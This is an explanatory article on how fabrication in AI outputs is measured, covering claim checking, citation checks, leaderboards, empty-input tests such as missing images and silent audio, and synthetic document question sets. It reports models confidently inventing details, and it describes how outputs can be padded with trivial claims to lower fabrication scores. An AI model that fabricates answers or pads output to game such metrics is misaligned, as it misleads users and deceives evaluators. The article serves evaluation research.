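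An entailment classifier estimates whether the article implies the summary, contradicts it or does neither. Its scores correlated at 0.43 with the annotators' judgements of whether a summary was faithful, compared with 0.20 for ROUGE-1. When Maynez and colleagues used it to choose among the four models' summaries of each article, the share of faithful summaries rose to 31.5%, from 26.9% for BertS2S alone. ROUGE-1 fell from 38.4 to 35.9, so an evaluator who relied on ROUGE would have rejected the improvement.

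### Six claims, step by step

Current methods apply the same comparison to smaller pieces of text:

1. Split the output into claims that each state one thing and make sense alone. "It will cost £240,000" becomes "The roof repairs will cost £240,000".
2. Find the passages in the source that bear on each claim. If the source is short, the judge can read all of it.
3. Label each claim as supported, contradicted or without basis.
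4. Divide the number of claims with each label by the total number of claims.

Suppose a council notice reads: "Harbour Street library will close on 3 March while builders repair its roof. The work will take eight weeks and cost £240,000. Readers can return books to the town hall." A model summarises it: "The Harbour Street library will close on 3 March for roof repairs. The work will take six weeks and cost £240,000. Readers can return books to the town hall, and the council will waive late fees."

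| Claim | Passage in the notice | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The library will close on 3 March | "will close on 3 March" | Supported |
| The closure is for roof repairs | "while builders repair its roof" | Supported |
| The work will take six weeks | "eight weeks" | Contradicted |
| The work will cost £240,000 | "cost £240,000" | Supported |
| Readers can return books to the town hall | "return books to the town hall" | Supported |
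| The council will waive late fees | None | Without basis |

Four of the six claims are supported, so precision is 67%. One claim is a misreading and one is a fabrication, or 17% each. If the only labels were supported and unsupported, 33% of the claims would be unsupported, the same figure as for a summary that misstated both the duration and the cost but invented nothing. The two summaries need different corrections, because one model miscopies numbers and the other also adds an offer the council never made.

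If the search in the second step misses the right passage, a supported claim looks like a fabrication. The judge can also miss a contradiction because it never receives the relevant passage. Large sources such as Wikipedia make both mistakes more likely.

### FActScore

FActScore is the best-known version of this procedure for long answers. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and had annotators check them against Wikipedia. InstructGPT and ChatGPT answered from memory, while PerplexityAI could search the web. The annotators split each biography into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each. The score is the share of these facts that Wikipedia supports, averaged over biographies:

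f(y) = supported facts in y / all facts in y

FActScore = average of f(y) over the prompts that the model answered

Sentences would have been too coarse a unit to check, because ChatGPT's contained an average of 4.4 facts each, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

The annotators used three labels, but these were supported, not supported and irrelevant. The published figures give the following shares once refusals to answer are excluded:

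| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts per biography | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| Supported (FActScore) | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Not supported | 43% | 32% | 12% |
| Irrelevant | 14% | 10% | 16% |
| Unsupported facts per biography (approximate) | 11 | 11 | 5 |

ChatGPT scored almost 16 points higher than InstructGPT, mainly because it wrote more supported facts. Both models wrote about eleven unsupported facts per biography. PerplexityAI lost more points for irrelevant facts, often copied from its search results, than for unsupported ones.

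"Not supported" also covers several kinds of error. Min and colleagues examined 30 such facts from PerplexityAI. Thirteen contradicted a sentence in Wikipedia, as when a "Pitcher of the Week" award became "Pitcher of the Year". Seven were claims that the relevant page would probably have mentioned if true, such as an actress's role in *Cleopatra*. The researchers call these page-level contradictions, but under the three labels above they are claims without basis. The other ten included subjective statements and annotators' mistakes. If the sample is typical, about 3% of PerplexityAI's facts had no basis in Wikipedia, although 30 examples leave a wide margin of error.

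Checking claims against Wikipedia can confuse fabrication with copied errors. InstructGPT and ChatGPT had no document to work from, so Wikipedia stood in for one, but PerplexityAI had its search results. A claim copied from a mistaken web page has support in the input even if Wikipedia contradicts it. To measure what a system with a search tool invents, a judge needs the passages the system retrieved. A second comparison with a trusted reference can then show how often those passages were wrong.

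### Adding recall

A model can get a good FActScore by writing very little, as with CHAIR, and Min and colleagues leave measuring recall to later work. Errors were also more common near the end of a biography, much as invented objects tend to come late in a caption.

Measuring recall requires a list of facts that a good answer should contain. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) reports that one early shortcut was to set a target number of facts based on the median number of claims that a group of models produced. The target then depends on how much those models write. *LongRecall* (2025) instead measures how many relevant facts from an input corpus a text captures.

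Jafari and colleagues build the list from documents retrieved for each question. A language model extracts the facts, removes duplicates and rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question (r) and for centrality to the topic (s). The importance of a fact is:

importance = α(r − 1)/4 + β(s − 1)/4

where α and β set how much each rating counts. Weighted recall is the total importance of the facts that the answer covers, divided by the total importance of all the facts on the list. With α = β = 0.5, a fact rated 5 on both scales has an importance of 1, and one rated 2 on both has 0.25. Missing the closing date of the library would therefore cost more than missing the price of the roof.

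They tested six fairly small or old models. These are unweighted results for three of them on LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Claims per reference fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.9% | 30.3% | 28.2% | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 38.6% | 42.6% | 36.8% | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28.6% | 44.4% | 30.4% | 8.1 |

Gemini covered slightly more of the reference facts than GPT-4o mini, but it made over 50% more claims, and a smaller share of its claims were supported. According to the abstract, models do substantially better on precision than on recall. That holds for the other two question sets, but on LongFact three of the six models had higher recall than precision.

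This study labels claims as supported, contradicted or not supported, a distinction that FActScore lacks. "Not supported" was the largest group for every model on every set of questions, but its share is not a fabrication rate, because many of these claims may have had support that the study's search did not find. On biographies of the same 183 people that Min and colleagues used, GPT-4o mini had a precision of 13.3%, compared with 58.3% for the older ChatGPT in the earlier study. A newer model is unlikely to be that much worse. The gap more probably arose because the judge saw only a few retrieved documents, while the earlier study's human annotators could look through Wikipedia.

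### Marking spans in retrieved answers

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches for relevant passages and gives them to a language model to answer from. Evaluators of these systems can mark unsupported words in the answer directly, as the annotators of the BBC summaries did, instead of splitting the answer into claims. In the library summary, an annotator would mark "six" as a misreading and "the council will waive late fees" as a fabrication.

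Marked spans show readers exactly which words to distrust, and they avoid arguments about where one claim ends and another begins. But they change the error rates. The fabrication and the misreading were equal when counted by claim, yet the fabrication covers 6 of the summary's 36 words (17%) and the misreading only one (3%). Measuring by share of words therefore gives long fabrications more weight than short ones, whatever their consequences.

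### Quotations and citations

Quotations are the easiest claims to check, because a program can search for them. In *SEER*, Sampath, Aran and Mower Provost (2025) asked 14 open models to copy out the phrases that express emotion in transcripts of real speech. Their program searches the transcript for each phrase, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and counts the phrase as hallucinated if it finds no exact match. On single sentences, the three worst models, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer, hallucinated 12.3% to 16.3% of the phrases they returned.

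Models that had to reproduce the passage and put markers around the phrases had rates of 5% or less. However, the researchers gave this version of the task only to larger models, so the low rates may be due to model size rather than the format.

Exact matching needs no judge model and leaves little room for dispute, but a phrase fails whether the model invented it or changed one word while copying. To separate the two, an evaluator can look for the closest passage in the source and count a near match as a misquotation. Exact matching also doesn't check whether a quotation is good evidence for the model's claim. On five-sentence passages, models marked emotional phrases in up to half of the sentences that human annotators considered neutral, and those phrases could all have been exact quotations.

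Citations need more steps, because a reference can be wrong in several ways:

- The cited work does not exist. This is a fabrication.
- The work exists, but the author, year or title is wrong. If the correct details were in the input, this is a misreading.
- The work exists and the details are right, but it does not support the claim. The citation is real, and the claim itself needs a label.

A program can check whether a cited work exists by searching for its title in a library catalogue and comparing the details. A person or a judge model then has to read the work to check the claim. If the system received a fixed set of documents, the existence check is simpler, because any citation outside that set has no basis in the input. Otherwise, a real work missing from the catalogue will look invented, so evaluators should search elsewhere before counting the citation as fabricated.

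Suppose an answer has ten citations. One is to a work that does not exist, two give the wrong year, and two do not support their claims. Half of the citations are faulty, but the fabrication rate is 10%. Readers who see only the 50% figure cannot tell whether to check for nonexistent works or reread real ones.

Reviewers easily overlook these errors. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) lists 20 kinds of error, including fabricated citations and invented technical terms. The researchers based the list on 68 questions and answers, working with scientists who judged a system's answers about their own papers. When ten other scientists tried the list, it appeared to help them notice citation errors and subtle hallucinations they had missed, but this was a small interview study and did not measure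 detection rates. Min and colleagues found that PerplexityAI's citations had little correlation with factual precision, so citations still need to be checked.

### Grounding leaderboards

Leaderboards apply these checks to many models, usually by giving each model the same documents and measuring how well they support its output. The AI company Vectara has run one for summaries since 2023, and it had covered more than 160 models by the time of *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025). The poster reports that specially trained hallucination detectors performed poorly on difficult summaries from ten models. It proposes a different judge, which is given other human-labeled summaries of the same article before it assesses a new one. This judge's verdicts match human judgments more often.

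Vectara has since replaced the original test with a larger and harder one, designed for models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model's rates on the two tests are not comparable, because a rise could come entirely from the harder documents.

Google's FACTS benchmark includes FACTS Grounding, which tests answers based on a supplied document, but the benchmark's headline results cover factual accuracy more broadly. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, an AI-generated summary of the paper, reports that the best models got facts wrong about a third of the time. That figure includes wrong answers from memory, so it doesn't measure how often models add claims that a supplied document doesn't contain.

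A leaderboard's rate also depends on whether it includes misreadings and whether it is calculated over claims or outputs. The library summary has a fabrication rate of 17% by claims but 100% by outputs.

### How finely to split

The number of claims in a text depends partly on how the evaluator divides it, so the same summary can have different fabrication rates. "The council will waive late fees" could be counted as one claim or as two, that the library charges late fees and that the council will waive them. Counting it as two raises the fabrication rate of the library summary from 1/6 (17%) to 2/7 (29%). Counting the closure and its reason as one claim instead gives 1/5 (20%), and counting whole sentences gives 1/3 (33%).

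Using the same program to split every model's text into claims makes comparisons fairer but does not remove the problem, because models write differently. A model that puts fabricated details in long descriptive phrases may lose more points than one that states them briefly. Evaluators can test how much this matters by splitting the same outputs in two ways and checking whether the models' ranking changes.

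Very fine splitting can also lose the connections between claims. "The library closed because the roof leaked" may become "the library closed" and "the roof leaked", which may both be true even if the library closed for another reason. Martin-Boyle and colleagues describe an answer about tests of a microphone array in which a scientist noticed an error in the order of events that the model's developer had missed. Such an error would be harder to see in a list of separate facts, unless the splitter keeps order and cause as separate claims.

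### Truth, inference and padding

Suppose the library summary also mentions that the town hall is on Market Square, which is true but absent from the notice. Under the strict rule, this is a fabrication, and the rate rises to 2/7. Maynez and colleagues checked such cases in a second round, in which annotators could use Wikipedia and Google. For BertS2S, 26.9% of summaries were faithful to the article, and another 7.8% contained additions or distortions but were true. Reporting the two figures separately lets readers apply the rule that suits their purpose.

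Inferences are harder to judge by a rule. The library's eight-week closure from 3 March ends on 28 April, so "the library should reopen at the end of April" follows from the notice, even though the notice never mentions reopening. A judge that looks only for matching words would mark this as a fabrication. Maynez and colleagues accept anything a reader can infer from the document, but their annotators were sometimes stricter. For example, "President Obama" counts as misused material if an article mentions Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting them. Written instructions with examples can make such decisions more consistent, and evaluators should publish those instructions with the rate.

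A single mistake can also lead to more than one false claim. A model that misread the duration as six weeks might add that the library will reopen in mid-April. The notice contradicts both claims, but the second follows from the first. It is reasonable to count both when measuring what readers will wrongly believe, but only the first should count when measuring how often the model misreads its source. FActScore's annotators labeled some facts "irrelevant" because they depended on an earlier unsupported one, which keeps them out of the "not supported" count but still lowers the score.

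Padding a summary with trivial supported claims lowers its fabrication rate, because the rate is divided by the total number of claims. The library summary could add that Harbour Street has a library, that the library has a roof, that the roof needs repair, that the repairs will cost money, that the town has a town hall and that the library has readers. All six are supported, so the fabrication rate falls from 17% to 8%, although the summary still includes the fabricated claim that late fees will be waived. Maynez and colleagues describe an even simpler way to game a support score, which is to copy the first sentence of the document.

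Recall does not penalise padding, because the extra claims remove none of the important facts. Weighting claims by importance would help if it applied to precision as well as recall, but FActScore gives every fact equal weight, and *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, makes the same assumption. A simpler safeguard is to remove duplicate and trivial claims before counting, and to report the number of fabrications per output beside the rate, because padding does not change that number.

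## Tests in which there is nothing to report

Evaluators can avoid most of the judgement that claim checking requires by giving a model an input that contains no answer. If a recording contains no speech, every word in the transcript is a fabrication. So is a description of a photograph that nobody supplied, or a figure for the rent of a tenant who appears in none of the documents. The judge only has to decide whether the model gave a specific answer:

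fabrication rate = specific answers / inputs that contain no answer

When the input contains nothing to report, even a lucky guess counts as fabrication. Speech researchers ran an early test of this kind when they counted false alarms on recordings without speech. Recent tests apply the idea to audio, images and documents on a much larger scale. Their results are easy to misuse, because the fabrication rate on empty inputs is not the rate in ordinary use, and a model that never answers anything gets a perfect score.

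### Recordings without speech

In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 audio files without speech. Most of the files came from AudioSet, a large collection of YouTube clips. The rest were clips from three other sound collections and 9,301 files of silence and artificial noise. The researchers used the collections' labels to remove anything that might include a human voice. They also left out all music, because the labels did not reliably separate songs from instrumental pieces.

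Whisper produced words or numbers for 121,378 files, or 40.3%. Its output was repetitive, and the ten most common phrases made up half of all the hallucinations:

| Output | Share of hallucinations |
|---|---|
| thank you | 24.8% |
| thanks for watching | 10.3% |
| so | 3.8% |
| thank you for watching | 2.6% |
| the | 2.5% |
| you | 2.2% |

Some of the rarer outputs were credits for subtitle writers. The researchers conclude that training on video subtitles strongly influenced what Whisper writes when there is nothing to transcribe.

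The length of a recording affected whether Whisper wrote text more than the kind of sound did. Barański and colleagues took 200 of the sounds and cut or repeated them to fixed lengths. Whisper wrote text for 52.1% of the one-second versions, 11.6% of the ten-second versions and 62.3% of the thirty-second versions. The same sound usually produced different text at different lengths.

The researchers then turned the phrases into a filter, which they call a Bag of Hallucinations. They kept phrases that had appeared more than four times and that a statistical model of English rated as improbable. The list includes "Thanks for watching" but omits "Thank you", the most common hallucination, because people say it so often that deleting it everywhere would damage accurate transcripts.

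To test the filter, they added new non-speech sounds to 80 spoken sentences that Whisper transcribes correctly. These are the results when the sounds came before or after the speech and did not overlap with it:

| Treatment | WER |
|---|---|
| None | 104.8% |
| Remove repetitions and listed phrases from the transcript | 17.1% |
| Cut out non-speech audio first with a speech detector (SileroVAD) | 8.0% |
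| Both | 6.5% |

The filter helps, although the speech detector works better. Barański and colleagues also report that the filter reduced detected hallucinations to 0.0%, but this result was guaranteed because they counted only repetitions and listed phrases as hallucinations, and the filter deletes both.

Three papers from 2026 also tested Whisper large-v3 on audio without speech:

- Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, used three public sound collections.
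- Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, used room tone, music and other sounds.
- Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, used a non-speech test set of their own.

| Researchers | Sounds | Recordings with text |
|---|---|---|
| Barański and colleagues | Mixed sounds, noise and silence | 40.3% |
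| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | FSD50K | 21.4% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | ESC-50 | 44.3% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | UrbanSound8K | 76.1% |
| Zolkepli | Room tone | 61.9% |
| Zolkepli | FSD50K | 89.9% |
| Zolkepli | Music | 97.0% |
| Aparin and colleagues | Their full non-speech test set | 86.9% |

The same recogniser's fabrication rate therefore ranges from 21% to 97%. Even the two tests on sounds from FSD50K produced very different rates, 21.4% and 89.9%. They used different selections of clips, but the software settings probably matter more. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala left on Whisper's built-in filter, which discards a transcript when Whisper estimates a high probability that nobody is speaking. In Zolkepli's test, Whisper wrote something for every clip, which suggests that no such filter was active.

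The results also depend on what counts as text. Zolkepli's figures in the table count only outputs that contain words. If a lone full stop also counts, all three figures rise to 100%. An invented full stop is harmless to most readers, so counting only outputs with words is more useful, but researchers have to state which count they report.

In these tests, the larger version of Whisper was more likely to write text when there was nothing to transcribe. On ESC-50, the small version wrote text for 23.5% of clips and large-v3 for 44.3%. Aparin and colleagues found a similar difference, with 72.6% for the small version and 86.9% for large-v3.

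Newer recognisers fail in the same way. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) presents a system for whispered speech (the name does not refer to OpenAI's recogniser) and tests it on noise recordings for which the correct output is no text. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2% of the recordings, Funasr-ASR for 29.3%, and the paper's own system for 4.5%. The researchers chose their own recordings instead of using the sound collections in the table, so these figures do not show whether the newer systems are better than Whisper.

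### Questions about missing images

An image test can leave out the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" and sent them to models with no image attached. They call an answer a mirage if the model responds as though it had seen an image and shows no doubt. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, among the strongest available in late 2025.

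On average, the models produced mirages for more than 60% of the questions. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most of the models. The invented details were often precise. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number, "BYR 3342". GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle when asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide.

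Asadi and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge whether each response mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty, and they counted every response that did neither as a mirage. This judgment is much easier than checking a caption against a photograph, but the resulting count misses hedged inventions, as other counts of confident errors do. It could also include general answers that describe no image. The researchers tried to prevent this by adding "Answer based on the image" to ambiguous questions, such as one about the phase of the moon.

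They also measured how well models do on standard image tests without the images. Four models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average across six tests. The published counts for three of the tests allow a closer look at two of the models:

| Test | GPT-5.1 with images | GPT-5.1 without | Gemini 3 Pro with images | Gemini 3 Pro without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 76.0% | 47.9% | 81.0% | 44.6% |
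| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 65.5% | 43.9% | 77.8% | 37.9% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 61.5% | 43.8% | 68.8% | 32.1% |

On these three tests, Gemini 3 Pro kept only about half of its accuracy, well below the paper's reported average. Random guessing would score 20% to 25%, so some of the remaining accuracy is luck. GPT-4o, an older model, did about as well on a related test. It answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU correctly without the image, according to *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025).

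These scores don't measure how often models fabricate, because a model can often work out an answer from general knowledge or the wording of the question, and the instructions for the three tests in the table required it to choose one of the options. They do show that accuracy can't detect a mirage, because a model can describe an imaginary scan and still choose the right diagnosis. In the most extreme case, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 chest X-ray questions with the images removed. On new questions from the same collection, it beat the leading image models and beat radiologists by more than ten percent on average.

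### Documents written from an answer key

A test of absence is harder to build with documents, because the evaluator has to be sure that the answer is nowhere in them. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, solves this by creating the facts before the documents. Roig works for the company Kamiwaza AI and named the method RIKER. It has four steps:

1. A program fills a database with invented people, properties, dates and amounts, and records how they are related.
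2. Templates turn the database into leases, sales agents' reports and staff evaluations. The same agent can appear in all three, as in a real company. No language model helps to write them.
3. The program generates questions from the database, together with an answer key.
4. The model under test receives all the documents and answers each question in a fixed format. A program compares the answers with the key.

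Most of the questions have answers. Some of these ask for a fact from one document, such as a monthly rent, and others require the model to count or add up facts from several. The remaining questions have no answer. Some ask about a person or company that appears in none of the documents, using a name from the unused part of the list that supplied the names that do appear. The others ask for a detail that a particular document lacks, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. The correct responses are "Unknown" and "N/A".

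RIKER's fabrication rate is the share of these unanswerable questions that the model gets wrong. Questions about people who do not exist give the clearest evidence of fabrication, because no document could justify a specific answer. Questions about missing details leave a little more doubt, because a model that gives the pet deposit from a neighbouring lease has attached a real figure to the wrong tenant, which is close to a misreading. The published rate combines both kinds of question.

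A program writes everything, so it can generate new documents with new names whenever an evaluator suspects that a model saw the old ones in training. Roig created four such collections and ran four models on each. The overall accuracy of the best two models varied by only 1.5 percentage points.

Fabrication rates were less stable in the first experiment, which covered 33 models. The shortest collection had about eleven unanswerable questions. Qwen3 Next invented answers to 40.9% of them, but to only 9.6% of the larger set in a longer collection. Roig attributes the odd result to the small number of questions. In a larger experiment, ten models answered four sets of questions about the same documents. Each set had 300 questions, 150 of them unanswerable. GLM 4.5's fabrication rate stayed between 1.2% and 2.7%, but Qwen3 235B's ranged from 11.2% to 18.5%. So even with 150 unanswerable questions,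 a gap of a few points between two models may come from the choice of questions.

### Finding facts and inventing them

In a follow-up, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) tested 35 open-weight models available by Christmas 2025. The table compares each model's accuracy on questions about a single document, which Roig calls grounding, with its fabrication rate. The documents filled about 32,000 tokens, and each model's figures come from the settings that gave it the best overall accuracy.

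| Model | Facts found when present | Answers invented when absent |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 97.7% | 1.9% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 98.2% | 5.3% |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 91.1% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 96.2% | 20.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96.7% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.0% | 53.0% |

GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B find facts almost equally well, but Llama invents answers about nine times as often. Qwen3 235B finds more facts than GLM 4.5 Air but invents more than three times as many answers. A test with only answerable questions would rank Qwen3 235B first and barely separate the other two.

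Roig describes the two abilities as "weakly correlated" but gives no coefficient. Across all 35 models, the published figures give a fairly strong correlation of about −0.69, so models that find more facts usually invent fewer answers. Much of this correlation comes from a few very weak models that do badly at both. Among the 15 models that found more than 90% of the facts, it is only about −0.14. Roig's description is therefore right for good models, and accuracy on answerable questions is a poor guide to which of them fabricate less.

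Model size does not reliably predict the fabrication rate either. At the best setting for each size, Llama 3.1 had a fabrication rate of 40.0% with 8 billion parameters, 49.5% with 70 billion and 26.5% with 405 billion.

Most models invented more when they had more text to read. These are the lowest rates that each of four models achieved at any setting:

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
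|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19.8% | 22.1% | 33.2% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |

Only 11 of the 35 models, not including GLM 4.5, were tested at 200,000 tokens, and all 11 had rates of at least 10%. The rate does not always increase with length. Llama 3.1 8B's rate fell from 40.0% to 32.2% between the two shorter lengths, while its overall accuracy also dropped. A buyer who saw only the first column would consider GLM 4.6 one of the safer choices, which is why an evaluator should test a model at the length people will use.

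Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. Users often set it to zero hoping for more factual answers. Roig compared zero with three higher temperatures in 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. One of the higher temperatures gave the lowest fabrication rate in 48 combinations (53%), and Roig concludes that raising the temperature reduces fabrication for most models.

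The count is weak evidence for that conclusion. Three of the four settings were above zero, so if temperature made no difference, one of those three would come out best about 75% of the time. Zero was the best single setting in 42 of the 90 combinations, about twice as often as chance would predict. Higher temperatures did clearly reduce endless repetition. At 200,000 tokens, GLM 4.7 got stuck in a loop on 2.59% of questions at temperature zero and 0.05% at the highest setting.

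The software that runs a model can also affect how often it invents answers. DeepSeek V3.1 invented answers to 6.4% of the unanswerable questions on one group of servers and 14.4% on another. Roig suspects that different versions of the same serving program caused the difference. Other models gave much more consistent results across hardware.

### From empty inputs to ordinary use

A rate of 53% on unanswerable questions does not mean that Llama 3.1 70B invents half of what it writes. If a fraction u of users' questions have no answer in the documents, and the model invents answers to a fraction F of those, then

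questions with an invented answer = u × F

With F at 53%, this is about 2.7% of all questions if one in twenty is unanswerable, and about 27% if half are. An evaluator can estimate u from a sample of real questions, but u will differ between, say, a lawyer who knows the files and a new customer who doesn't. The formula leaves out details that a model invents when the documents do contain the information. Finding those still requires claim checking.

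In speech recognition, the equivalent of u is the amount of audio without speech. Barański and colleagues detected no hallucinations when they gave Whisper 80 sentences with no added sound, but they had chosen those sentences because Whisper transcribed them correctly. When they added sounds lasting thirty seconds, the hallucination rate was 44.5%.

Real recordings vary even more. Zolkepli searched several collections for long repetitions and for words in places where a speech detector found no speech. This search can't find every fabrication, but it applies the same rule to every collection:

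| Collection | Clips flagged |
|---|---|
| AudioSet (uncut YouTube audio) | 54.70% |
| AMI (meetings) | 2.94% |
| GigaSpeech (podcasts and YouTube, cut to the speech) | 0.41% |
| People's Speech, clean part (read speech) | 0.01% |

AudioSet and GigaSpeech both contain YouTube audio, but GigaSpeech's editors removed most of the parts without speech. A developer who tests only on audio edited this way will see very few of these failures, while a user who leaves a recorder running in an empty room may see many. But removing silence would not eliminate them, because the HALAS annotators found invented phrases in clips that all contained speech.

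Missing images are probably rare in ordinary use, although an upload can fail or a program can drop an attachment without warning. Asadi and colleagues got their main results by sending questions to the models through the companies' programming interfaces. The models noticed the missing image more often in the ordinary chat applications, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" to the question removed most of that advantage. Automated systems may pass on such a line even when the file is missing.

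It is harder to find out whether a model ignores images that are present. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that the output alone does not reveal this. The paper compares a model's answers to the same question with and without the image, and treats the comparison as indirect evidence. The comparison can't be conclusive, because a model that correctly describes a healthy chest X-ray might have given the same description without the X-ray.

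### Pairing with answerable questions

A model that declines every question has a fabrication rate of zero but is useless. Evaluators usually pair the unanswerable items with similar answerable ones, so that a model that always refuses fails half of the test.

RIKER does this by generating both kinds of question from the same database. If G is the share of answerable questions that a model gets right and p is the share of questions that are answerable, its overall accuracy is

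accuracy = p × G + (1 − p) × (1 − F)

The table applies this formula to three of Roig's models and to an imaginary one that always declines:

| Model | G | F | Accuracy if half are answerable | Accuracy if 90% are answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 Air | 91.1% | 5.8% | 92.7% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 96.2% | 20.2% | 88.0% | 94.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.0% | 53.0% | 68.5% | 85.7% |
| Always declines | 0% | 0% | 50.0% | 10.0% |

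The model that always declines comes last in both columns, so pairing works as intended. But GLM 4.5 Air and Qwen3 235B swap ranks as the share of answerable questions crosses about 74%, so the evaluator's choice of mix can decide which model ranks higher. Reporting G and F separately avoids this and lets readers apply the mix they expect.

Answerable and unanswerable questions need to be as alike as possible, or a model could learn to recognise the unanswerable ones by their style. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, keep the question the same and change only the image. They pair each question with the correct image, a black image, a wrong image from the same field (such as another patient's X-ray) and a wrong image from a different field. They count mirages on the last three, and false abstentions, or refusals to answer, on the correct image.

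They used 1,000 questions to test a training method that teaches models to decline. The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with the trained figures averaged over four training runs, were:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Mirages, black image | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Mirages, wrong image from a different field | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Mirages, wrong image from the same field | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| False abstentions, correct image | 2.6% | 14.8% |

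The training almost eliminated mirages on black images but had much less effect on wrong images from the same field. A test with only blank inputs would therefore have exaggerated the improvement. It also would not have shown that the model now declines about one in seven questions it could have answered from the image.

False abstentions can rise far more than this. Ahmed and colleagues trained another model, InternVL3-8B, twice with the same method. The first run lowered its mirage rate from 70.7% to 13.5%, with false abstentions at 6.2%. The second run looks better by mirage rate alone, at 2.9%, but the model then declined 44.3% of the questions with a correct image, and its accuracy on those questions fell from 52.9% before training to 35.9%.

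Testing only on answerable questions can be just as misleading. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on correct images alone, its accuracy rose from 49.0% to 56.2%, but its mirage rate also rose, from 44.7% to 96.4%, because the training never rewarded it for declining to answer.

Wrong images are more realistic than black ones, but responses to them are harder to label. With another patient's X-ray, a judge has to decide whether the model invented a structure or misread one that was there. Two people who labelled a sample of the responses disagreed on 13 of 140 with a black image and on 46 of 140 with a wrong image from the same field.

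Speech tests can use the same kind of pairing. Zolkepli collected phrases that Whisper invents and used a speech synthesiser to make recordings in which a voice says them. A good recogniser should write "thanks for watching" when, and only when, someone says it. Of the five systems tested, a version of Whisper retrained on Malaysian speech wrote words for the fewest non-speech sounds, 9.3% compared with 89.9% for Whisper large-v3. But it recovered only 41.1% of the spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. Its training had included recordings without speech. Zolkepli then trained other versions with both kinds of recording, and the best of these wrote words for 2.4% of the room-tone clips and recovered 82.7% of the phrases.

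Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala report a similar pair of figures for a method that changes Whisper's internal states while it runs. In their development tests, applying the method to every recording reduced the share of non-speech clips for which Whisper produced text from 41.9% to about 2%, but Whisper then rejected 9.7% of real speech. When they applied it only to recordings that Whisper had flagged as possibly containing no speech, Whisper produced text for 8.2% of non-speech clips and rejected 1.9% of real speech. Neither version is better on both measures, so the choice depends on whether invented words or lost speech would do more harm.

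When two systems differ on both measures, an evaluator can adjust one system until their false abstention rates match and then compare their fabrication rates. Ahmed and colleagues did this with two training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B by adjusting how readily the trained models declined. The runs' mirage rates differed by 8.1 percentage points before the adjustment and by at most 2.7 at equal false abstention rates, so most of the apparent difference came from how readily each model declined.

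## Scoring wrong answers against admissions of ignorance

Closed-book questions come with no source text that a judge can check an answer against, so evaluators use confident wrong answers as a proxy for fabrication. They sort responses into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and score a wrong answer below an abstention. This removes the reward for guessing, but the published hallucination rates are easy to misread, because one model can have twice the hallucination rate of another and still give fewer wrong answers.

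### What the stand-in loses

A closed-book test counts a baseless guess as knowledge if it is right and as a hallucination if it is wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model that guesses "September 10" when asked for a birthday it has no information about, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being correct. Questions about facts missing from a set of documents avoid this problem, because any specific answer to them is a fabrication.

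A wrong answer can also have a basis in the training data. The model may repeat a falsehood that was common there, give a fact that has since changed, or mix up two people with similar names, which is closer to misreading than to invention. Evaluators usually can't tell these cases apart without the training data.

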